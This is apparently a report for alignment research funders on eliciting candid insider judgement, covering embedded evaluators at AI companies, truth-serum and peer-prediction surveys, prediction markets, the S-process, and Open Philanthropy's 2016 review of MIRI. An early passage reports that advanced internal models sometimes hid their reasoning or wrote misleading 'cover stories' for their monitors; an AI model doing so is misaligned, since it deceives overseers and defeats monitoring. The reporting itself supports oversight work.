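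The gap between private and public views was smaller than the headline suggests. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had publicly warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and both companies' chief executives had acknowledged the risks. In private, some employees went further and doubted whether some models should ever be released and whether executives could be trusted to decide. Since journalists do not sample their sources at random, the report cannot show what share of employees felt this way.

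According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Anyone funding research that relies on reading a model's reasoning would want to know this, and people inside the companies knew it first. A funder should treat such a report only as a reason to ask questions, because anonymous sources cannot show readers the transcripts.

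### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies let outside assessors in. METR's first project at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR examined internal data, interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, and took no payment from the company. In October Anthropic announced it was giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto METR's publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

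METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had used its right to redact to withhold a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, which could also revoke its authority. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but publicly contradicted the company by finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That is some evidence of independence, although Anthropic can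 still end the arrangement.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The terms differ.

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes.
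- Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it can examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

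These rules make it hard for an assessor to collect private doubts. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

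These projects appeal to funders mainly because assessors can test claims on models that outside researchers never see. For example, Apollo asks whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers' controls. Agendas that rely on monitoring depend on the answer, and a university team could not get it. But these projects assess a company's risks, and a funder would also want to know which published alignment methods the company's researchers have tried and abandoned. Assessors who take no money from the company need other donors, who could suggest that question.

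Readers should still ask for as much evidence as possible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on opaque judgement when no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. Two competent assessors could examine the same redacted data and disagree, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

A funder could also copy the arrangement on a smaller scale. The grant agreement might let a technically qualified outsider spend two weeks with the team, read its experiment logs and talk to any of its members. The team could redact unpublished ideas but not failed experiments, and the visitor could disclose any redactions. Staff will be guarded if they think the visit could end their funding, so the visitor should report on results and never on who said what.

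### Whom to ask, and what

Insiders often keep quiet because nobody has asked them, so a funder may not need special access. Braun reported that leading interpretability researchers could handle far more questions about funding proposals than they get.

| Whom to ask | What they are likely to know | What may distort their answers |
|---|---|---|
| People who left in the past two years | Dropped projects, and why colleagues leave | Grievances, loyalty, shares, confidentiality agreements |
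| Researchers on neighbouring agendas | Whether the results are useful, and whether attempts to reproduce them failed | Competition for the same money |
| Junior staff | What happened in experiments they ran themselves | Dependence on references, and a partial view of the agenda |

The interviewer should put the same questions to everybody, beginning with facts.

- What did you try in the past year that did not work and that nobody wrote up? Every active researcher should have an answer. If the whole team says "nothing", its members are being guarded or aren't trying anything difficult.
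- Which published result on this agenda do you no longer believe, and what changed your mind? If several people independently name the same result, the funder should pay for a replication.
- What would you work on if every agenda had equal funding and paid the same? This separates belief in the agenda from the incentives Braun described.
- If you have left, what would have made you stay? "More computing power" and "a reason to think it would work" are very different answers.

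People in every field complain, so the funder needs a comparison. Finding that 8 of 20 researchers would switch agendas is alarming if the usual number is 3, but unremarkable if it is 9. The simplest way to make the comparison is to ask the same questions about two or three agendas at once.

### Anonymity in a group of 20

Leaving out names does not protect anybody in a group of 20, because a report that "a junior researcher who came from physics" doubts the main result could identify one person to all 19 colleagues. An outside interviewer should hold the notes, give the funder only a summary and delete the notes on an agreed date. The interviewer should also invite all 20 people, so that taking part reveals nothing about anyone's opinions.

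The summary should give totals for the whole group, avoid breakdowns for fewer than five people and paraphrase quotations, because colleagues recognise each other's phrasing. If all 20 people have doubts, it is safer to write "more than half", because "all" would reveal everyone's answer. Before anyone answers, the interviewer should show them a sample summary so they know what the funder will see.

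Survey designers sometimes protect people further by having each person toss a coin in private. Each person says "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that someone has doubts. With 20 people, about 10 should get heads, so 14 yeses would imply that 4 of the other 10 have doubts, or 40%. But the estimate is unreliable in a group this small. If 8 of the 20 really had doubts, the number of yeses would usually fall between 11 and 17, giving estimates from 10% to 70%. The method works better with several hundred people.

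### How to read silence

Suppose 12 of the 20 people surveyed reply, and 3 of them no longer believe the main result. That is 25% of those who replied, but the share of all 20 could be as low as 15% if none of the other eight has stopped believing it, or as high as 55% if they all have. A funder should work out both limits before drawing a conclusion. If the two limits would lead to different decisions, it is worth seeking more replies.

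An insider's silence may have nothing to do with doubt. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody was available. Many other interviewees criticised the institute, and the study got little of its side. It would have been unfair for a funder to treat that silence as agreement with the critics. Someone else who knew and respected the institute's work could have given the other view.

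A researcher's silence is more informative when it is limited to one agenda. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that a researcher doubts an agenda, and the researcher declines to discuss it but talks freely about three others. If 30% of doubters would do that but only 10% of other researchers, the chance of doubt rises to 67%. Before drawing that conclusion, the funder should ask whether a confidentiality agreement or a close friendship prevents the researcher from answering, since either would cause the same silence whatever the researcher thought.

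## Methods that reward candour

Anonymity makes it safer for insiders to be honest, but it gives them no reason to think hard before they answer. If they make forecasts, a funder can wait for the outcome and pay whoever was right. But a funder can't score opinions about whether an agenda is stagnant, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Economists and computer scientists have designed rules for such cases. Some base people's pay on how their answers relate to other people's, and others remove anything a person could gain by lying. The rules come with proofs that honesty is the best strategy, but the proofs rest on assumptions that a few dozen people who all know each other can easily break.

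### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the best-known of these rules in *Science* in 2004. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the group will choose each answer. (AE Studio collected predictions of this kind, but did not score them.) Each answer then earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common.

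Suppose 35% of insiders call an agenda stagnant, but on average they predicted that 20% would. "Stagnant" scores ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.56, and "healthy" scores ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.21. The funder pays more to insiders with higher scores.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains that this method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose insiders who doubt an agenda guess that 40% of their colleagues do too, while insiders without doubts guess 10%, and everyone knows that guesses differ in this way. A doubter then expects the average prediction to be 22%, because 60% of colleagues will have guessed only 10%. The doubter therefore expects "stagnant" to be more common than predicted and score 0.60, while "healthy" scores −0.26. An insider without doubts expects the reverse, with 0.03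 for "healthy" and −0.26 for "stagnant". Both expect to earn most by telling the truth, even though the doubter expects to be in the minority. If the funder instead paid people for agreeing with the majority, doubters would learn to say "healthy".

These examples use ordinary averages, but the full rule uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that disagreement among the predictions lowers this mean and so raises the scores. If four people predict 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, the ordinary average is 20% but the geometric mean is 16%, and "stagnant" would score 0.78 instead of 0.56. The full rule also scores each person's predictions against the actual shares, so careless predictions cost money.

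The proof assumes that everybody starts with the same beliefs and updates them rationally. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets this condition. Honesty is also the best choice only for someone who expects others to be honest. The reward for honesty shrinks towards zero if everybody already knows how opinion divides, or if people give the same answer for different reasons. Both are likely in alignment, where one researcher may call an agenda stagnant because its experiments failed and another because its founder left.

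The rule has still done well in experiments. Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. They told some participants that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third would win $25. Those participants claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group did, even when the researchers also offered everyone 10 cents for each item they claimed to know. In another experiment, the researchers paid people by the rule without explaining it, and false claims declined as the survey went on. This suggests that the payments had an effect beyond that of telling people their honesty was being scored. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* found that the rule also reduced lying about coin flips and dice rolls, and that higher pay without the rule did not.

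### Asking psychologists to confess

The most relevant field test is John, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. It asked whether they had ever, for example, left out measures that did not work or falsified data. The researchers promised some respondents a donation to a charity of their choice, which would be larger the higher their answers scored for truthfulness.

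Admissions rose more for practices that psychologists found harder to defend. The share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, while the share who admitted failing to report all of a study's measures, which most psychologists saw as a minor fault, rose only from 63.4% to 66.5%. Anonymity alone had evidently produced most of the admissions of common practices, and the payments helped mainly with the embarrassing ones. John and colleagues also asked respondents how many other psychologists had used each practice and how many of those would admit it, and used the answers to estimate how much the admissions understated the truth.

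The results are easy to misread because, as *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* explains, somebody who admits to a practice may have done it once or in every paper. A funder who asks insiders whether they have ever dropped a failed experiment should also ask how often. *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists* put the same questions to members of Italy's psychology association and found broadly similar admission rates, although only 24% of those invited replied.

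### The truth serum in a group of 20

The psychologists were mostly strangers to each other, and no single answer could affect the totals. But in a group of 20, each person is 5% of the total. If seven people say "stagnant" and the average prediction is 20%, the answer scores 0.56. If one of the seven is too afraid to say so, it scores 0.41. One person who predicts 1% instead of 20% adds about 0.15 to the score of everyone who says "stagnant".

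Experts disagree about how much the number of respondents matters. Weaver and Prelec say that honest answers still score better on average in very small groups, although the scores are less stable. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* says that the group must exceed a minimum size, which whoever runs the survey can't know because it depends on the respondents' prior beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the need for many respondents a major drawback, and gives 16 as a minimum for a question about whether to publish. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) lists versions designed for small groups.

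A better formula would not fix the social problems. A $100 bonus is trivial compared with a job or a friendship, and in the recognition experiment participants could gain only 10 cents an item by lying. The payments can also reveal the answers. If "stagnant" scores well and a junior researcher gets a larger cheque than a colleague, both can work out what the other said. An outside interviewer could avoid this by donating everyone's combined bonuses to charity, but then each person has less reason to care about their own score.

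A funder with 20 insiders should probably collect the predictions and skip the payments. The predictions take respondents an extra minute and are useful even without payments. If 35% report doubts but the prediction was 20%, that suggests doubts are more common than the doubters realise.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also help a funder choose between answers. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) notes that this can be an answer only a minority gave.

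Their example was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule correctly picks it. Across 490 questions, on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

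Applying the rule to the survey above would give the answer "stagnant", even though 65% of insiders think the agenda is healthy. A funder should not accept that answer. The rule works when the minority knows something the majority doesn't and can foresee the majority's mistake. But insiders often keep their doubts to themselves, so their colleagues will underestimate how common doubt is, whether or not it is justified. "Stagnant" could therefore be surprisingly popular even when the agenda is healthy. The questions in the 2017 tests also had answers that someone could look up or an expert could supply.

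A surprisingly popular doubt is a good reason for the funder to go back to the doubters, through the interviewer, and ask what they know. If four of them describe the same failed experiment, the funder can check their account.

### Peer prediction

Respondents to the truth serum have to predict other people's answers because nobody knows in advance how opinions are related. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) proposed peer prediction for cases where the designer does know. Respondents give only their own answer. The method converts that answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say and pays the respondent according to the forecast's accuracy.

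Suppose a funder knows that a colleague of someone who thinks the agenda is stagnant has a 60% chance of thinking so too, and that a colleague of someone who thinks it is healthy has a 20% chance. If an insider says "stagnant", the rule enters a forecast of 60% on their behalf. If they say "healthy", it enters 20%. The penalty is the squared error, as in the Brier score, so lower is better. If the colleague answers honestly, the average penalties are:

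| | Says "stagnant" | Says "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is stagnant | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Thinks it is healthy | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Honesty gives the lower penalty in both rows. But if all 20 insiders say "healthy" whatever they think, the rule forecasts a 20% chance of hearing "stagnant", nobody says it, and everyone's penalty is 0.04. That is lower than anyone could expect from honesty, and a person who said "stagnant" instead would get a penalty of 0.36. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer and the answers contain no information. Friends would not need to discuss it, since "healthy" is the obvious thing to say about each other's work.

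Peer prediction can make people less honest in practice. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had people play a repeated online game under a version of this method. Players often settled on uninformative answers to earn more, while those who got a fixed payment were mostly honest.

Later designs reduce the problem by asking several questions and subtracting the agreement that would arise anyway, so people earn nothing by always giving the same answer. These designs need enough questions of the same kind, but a funder usually has only one agenda to ask about. The funder also doesn't know the 60% and 20% figures that the original method requires. When the people being asked are a few dozen acquaintances, peer prediction is the weakest of these methods.

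### Researchers who rank their own work

Researchers generally know which of their own projects is best. In 2021, the statistician Weijie Su proposed a way to use that knowledge, called the isotonic mechanism. An author with several papers at a conference ranks them before seeing any reviews. The organisers then change the review scores as little as possible to make them fit the ranking.

Suppose reviewers would give one of an author's papers 7 and the other 5. The scores stay the same if the author ranks the papers correctly, but a reversed ranking changes both to 6, because those are the closest scores consistent with it. Real reviews are noisy, so an honest ranking will sometimes even out the scores too, but on average it helps better papers keep their higher scores.

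Authors who would rather have a 7 and a 5 than two 6s therefore do better by being honest. Su's proof assumes that authors value an extra point on a high-scoring paper at least as much as on a low-scoring one. That assumption fails if the conference accepts everything that scores 6 or more, because an author who lies then gets two 6s and has both papers accepted. A funder should avoid combining such rankings with a fixed pass mark.

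The mechanism had a large trial at ICML 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, where 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. The adjusted scores were better estimates of what a paper would score on average than the original scores were. But the rankings did not affect which papers got in, so authors had nothing to gain by lying, and the trial did not test whether they would be honest when it counts. Buxin Su and colleagues proposed cautious uses at first, such as helping organisers decide which papers need another reviewer. In 2025 they reported that papers ranked highest by their authors had received twice as many citations as the ones ranked lowest, and that the rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. (Citations are a poor guide to whether results hold up, so this mainly shows that authors can tell which paper will attract attention.)

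This method appeals to funders because it works with a single team. Nobody's answer depends on anybody else's, so it doesn't matter who knows whom. The funder could ask a team with four projects to rank them confidentially, and say that the highest-ranked one will get the most money. If the team's leader puts the project that made the team famous last, the funder has reason to ask why. But the ranking can't show how the team compares with others, and all four projects could be stagnant.

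### Applicants who judge each other

The people best able to judge a proposal are often applying for the same money, and some would probably mark down their rivals. In an experiment by Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing (2016), people created images and reviewed each other's work for an exhibition. When they had to compete for places, reviews became less fair and reviewers agreed with each other less.

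Noga Alon and colleagues studied how to prevent this in *Sum of Us* (2011). Suppose 20 applicants vote on who should get four grants. The funder splits them at random into two groups of ten, and each group's votes choose two winners from the other group. No vote affects the voter's own chances, so applicants can't gain by voting against a stronger rival. The drawback is that the four best applicants may all land in the same group, and then two of them will lose. Alon and colleagues proved that no rule without randomness can both remove the incentive to lie and guarantee the winners any fixed fraction of the votes that the four most popular applicants received. With two random groups, the winners have on average at least a quarter of those votes, and the guarantee improves as the number of grants grows.

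The proof assumes that applicants care only about whether they themselves win. Two friends who agree to vote for each other would end up in different groups 53% of the time, and then both votes would count. Researchers may also vote for a former student, or against an agenda they dislike.

The astronomers' version is more practical. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposes that everyone who applies for telescope time should rank several other applications. The organisers combine these rankings and move applicants up the list if their own ranking was close to the combined one. Careless or hostile reviewers miss this boost, but so does anyone who correctly sees merit in a proposal that everyone else dislikes. That is a serious flaw for a funder who wants to find new agendas.

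The US National Science Foundation tried a similar scheme in 2013, in which 131 applicants each reviewed seven proposals. ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, has used distributed review for most of its proposals since 2021. Each applicant ranks ten other proposals and gets no bonus for agreeing with the rest, but applicants who don't return their reviews have their own proposal disqualified. More recently, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tested distributed review alongside its usual panel. Such a trial can show how far the two methods agree, but it takes years to learn whether the panel or the applicants chose better research.

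The main advantage of having applicants review each other's proposals is the number of reviews. If each applicant reviews ten proposals, each proposal gets ten reviews. If the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.25, the formula for averaging reviewers gives ten reviews a reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for three. This could have helped the Alignment Project, which had about a week to sift more than 800 applications.

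Having applicants review each other's proposals would help much less with 25 applicants from one small field, because they would recognise each other's work and have to withdraw from many of the reviews. A funder with two separate programmes could instead have applicants to each programme review proposals submitted to the other. The reviewers would not be competing with those applicants for the same money, but they would know less about the topic.

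### Markets on an agenda's milestones

A funder could open a prediction market, like the ones on replication, on whether a team's tool will by June find hidden flaws that the best existing tool misses. The price would again estimate the probability. The market rewards honesty because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by correcting it, without telling anybody their opinion.

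Traders in replication markets had no control over the results, but in a market on a team's own milestones, the people who know most can also influence the outcome. A researcher who bets that a tool will be late could delay it. If the funder bans team members from betting against their own milestones, it won't hear from the pessimists on the team, whose views it most wanted.

A small field also means few trades. Robin Hanson, an economist, designed an automated trader that always offers a price, so nobody has to wait for a partner. The funder covers the trader's losses, which for a yes-or-no question are capped at about 0.69 times a number the funder chooses, so choosing $1,000 limits the loss to about $693.

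But a market that costs the funder little also costs little to manipulate. Pushing the price from 50% to 80% in this one would take $916. If the team privately thought it had only a 20% chance of success, it would expect to lose $639 on the trade, which is little compared with a $2 million grant that depends on the price. Making the market 100 times larger would raise the team's expected loss to about $64,000, but the funder could then lose $69,300 on a single question.

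In theory, someone who manipulates the price in a prediction market attracts informed traders, who profit by pushing it back. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate. In alignment, though, the informed traders might be just a few people who know the team personally.

The best field evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and a third company bet on their own firms' affairs. There was little trading, and some employees had reasons to want a particular price, but the markets' forecasts still had up to 25% less squared error than those of the companies' experts. Google's prices were too optimistic, although this bias shrank as traders gained experience. These companies had far more employees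 than any alignment agenda has. With 20 insiders, it is simpler to ask each person privately for a probability and take the median. No grant should depend directly on a market price.

### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

Funders can also let evaluators compete for the right to direct the money, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its S-process (short for "simulation process"). For every application, each evaluator, called a recommender, draws a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, spending a little of each one's budget on whatever that person values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Funders can see what would happen under different budgets before they decide how much to trust each recommender.

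Because recommenders do not vote, a project can win funding if one of them values it highly, even if the rest dislike it. This suits unusual agendas, which tend to do badly when panels average their scores. The drawback is that one recommender who badly overrates a project can also get it funded.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened a similar platform to more donors in July 2026. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, wrote in the announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), that funders rank the evaluators and projects they want to support. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if funders with budgets of $1 million and $3 million both want a project to have at least $100,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000. If the larger funder wants the project to have $150,000, it pays the other $50,000 alone.

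Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The largest pledges were $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Confirmed evaluators included Zvi Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Habryka. Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by November, so nobody can yet know how the research will turn out.

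The platform is meant for donors who can't judge the work themselves. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka argues that rich people find it so hard to trust anyone with their giving that they rely on people they have known for years. On the platform, they can compare evaluators by reading their assessments and watching them debate. Habryka suggests that funders spend about 10 hours doing this if they don't already trust one of the evaluators, and 50 hours if they want to choose projects directly. By default, funders and other evaluators can see every evaluator's list of priorities, but evaluators can restrict who reads their written reasons. Evaluators may also use a pseudonym, which would let an insider build a record without angering colleagues. Habryka expects new funders to give pseudonymous evaluators less money because funders can't look up who they are.

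The process works only if the numbers match what evaluators believe. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommenders describes a colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million well. The colleague changed them when challenged. Another recommender, who may have been that colleague, commented that the figures made more sense in context. The work also took far longer than the promised 30 hours. The organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, which should help.

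### What a 2% fee encourages

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money granted on their recommendation and keeps another 3%. Large donors pay a lower rate. If funders granted $20 million this way in one round, all at the full rate, evaluators would share $400,000.

An evaluator who directs $3 million earns the same $60,000 fee whichever projects get the money, and so has no financial reason to prefer a fashionable agenda to a better one. But an evaluator who advises keeping a third of the money for a later round would earn $20,000 less. The fee therefore rewards evaluators for recommending that money be spent, even when they think nothing else is worth funding.

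The fee also rewards evaluators for attracting donors. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that recommenders will tell funders what they want to hear, perhaps more than a foundation's staff would, because they are keenly aware that they are competing with each other. Habryka's answer is that rivals with different worldviews will criticise each other's recommendations, while a foundation's staff share a reputation and have reason to present a united front. That is an advantage, but the fee doesn't pay for criticism directly. An evaluator who spends a week exposing a weak proposal makes an enemy, and the money may go to a different rival.

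The fee also does not depend on whether the research succeeds. Rounds take place every three months, so an evaluator could collect fees from eight of them before a two-year grant ended. Until then, funders can judge only how persuasive the evaluator is.

Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) is more optimistic. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, says that people can game the S-process to some extent, but that it would be obvious if they did. Mowshowitz also worried that taking part could distort evaluators' thinking, although this had not happened at the earlier fund. In a small community, obvious cheating is probably an easier problem than an evaluator's standards slipping a little because a friend is applying, which is much harder to notice. Some evaluators also run organisations that depend on the same group of donors.

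Funders can partly correct the incentives. They could pay an evaluator a fixed sum for assessments, including negative ones, and a bonus for criticism that stops a grant. They could also withhold part of the fee for two years and release it once someone outside the field has compared the evaluator's predictions with what happened.

### Choosing a method

The costs in this table are rough estimates for one question or one funding round.

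| Method | Main cost | Group size needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | A survey and a few thousand dollars in rewards | Preferably hundreds | Several experiments and a survey of over 2,000 psychologists |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A survey | Dozens, including some who know the answer | Good on questions with known answers |
| Peer prediction | A survey, rewards and knowledge of how opinions are related | Two in theory, but small groups can easily collude | Less honesty than fixed pay in one experiment |
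| Ranking one's own projects | Minutes per team | One team with several projects | A large trial in which nothing depended on the rankings |
| Voting in two random groups | An hour or two per applicant | Dozens, with several grants to award | A proof |
| Distributed review | A day or two per applicant | Dozens, preferably hundreds | Regular use in astronomy, but little on later results |
| Prediction market | About $700 to $70,000 per question, plus staff time | Dozens of active traders | Good results inside large companies |
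| S-process | 5% of the grants at Lightcone Commons | About six evaluators | Over $100 million distributed, with no study of the results |

Most of these methods are unsuitable for a funder assessing one agenda with 20 insiders. The funder can extend the anonymous survey at almost no cost by asking people to predict their colleagues' answers and asking each team's leader to rank the team's projects. If the funder also hires evaluators, at least one should earn the same fee whether or not the agenda is funded.

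## The signals tested on two past agendas

These signals would be easier to trust if someone had tested them on agendas whose later history is known, and two agendas have left enough of a record to try. Open Philanthropy reviewed agent foundations research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2016 and published its reasoning, and MIRI replied publicly. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, gained the support of the leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024 and lost much of it in 2025. A fair test uses only what a funder could have seen at each date.

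### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had concentrated on agent foundations since 2013. It reported having seven technical staff in 2016 and a budget of about $1.75 million. It worked outside mainstream academia, often on problems that belonged to no academic subfield. Open Philanthropy therefore thought that few people clearly had the background to judge MIRI's work.

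One of those problems was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who immediately sees everything that follows from what it knows. Such a reasoner can't be 10% sure that a distant digit of π is a 5, because mathematics determines the digit. A real reasoner who hasn't done the calculation has to be unsure, and MIRI wanted a theory of what probabilities that reasoner should assign.

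MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months for the review. Four were on logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more new staff. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

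Each of four papers went to two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) for review. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews, one or two per paper. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, called logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, saw a presentation of it and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially whether it would make advanced AI safer. After all the reviews were in, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss them.

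The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to Open Philanthropy, its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student might produce the total output in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. They also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the risks of AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's language models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

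Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its verdict, and because Christiano, who had thought about such questions for longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. It also wanted to support an unusual way of thinking, recognise MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem, and compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

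### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the outside reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied with probabilities, which he later published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was excited by the result |
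| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One outside reviewer found problems in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The outside reviewer thought it technically impressive |

Soares correctly predicted a lukewarm reception overall, but gave only a 10% chance of good reviews to the paper that got the clearest praise. Soares also wrote that it would be quite surprising if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer said the paper's proofs did not establish the result, though they could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

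MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that was true, their reaction had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost worthless as evidence. One reason to believe it came from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores. Reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with these themselves. If he was right, the difficulty of an agenda's mathematics would be a poor measure of its progress.

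This is a reasonable argument, but a stagnant team could make it too. A funder can use Soares's own numbers to estimate how much weight the reviews deserved. Soares believed that *Inductive Coherence* contributed to real progress, but gave it an 80% chance of "meh" or "bad" reviews. Suppose that a paper from a stagnant agenda would get such reviews 95% of the time (an invented figure). A "meh" or "bad" review then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 95, or 0.84, and would lower a funder's probability that the agenda is healthy from 40% to only 36%. A good review has a ratio of 20 to 5, and would raise that probability from 40% to 73%.

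In his longer defence, in a MIRI fundraising post and the discussion below it, Soares blamed part of the result on a misunderstanding. MIRI had not meant to present *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as separate achievements. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships between statements, and *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to learn from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the obvious methods for these two tasks, and efforts to reconcile them had led to logical induction. But the outside reviewers assessed each paper separately, and the proof in one of them had taken less than a week. Open Philanthropy had also left out a paper that Soares thought would impress reviewers more.

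Dewey kept asking which specific disaster would happen if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares also blamed himself for trying to answer instead of explaining that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote a summary of what MIRI seemed to be saying, and it turned out to contain many misunderstandings. A funder could send such a summary in the first week.

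One commenter was unpersuaded and doubted that MIRI could have hoped for a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. To the commenter, if even Dewey could not follow the case after 100 hours, MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The commenter bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

### The grants grow

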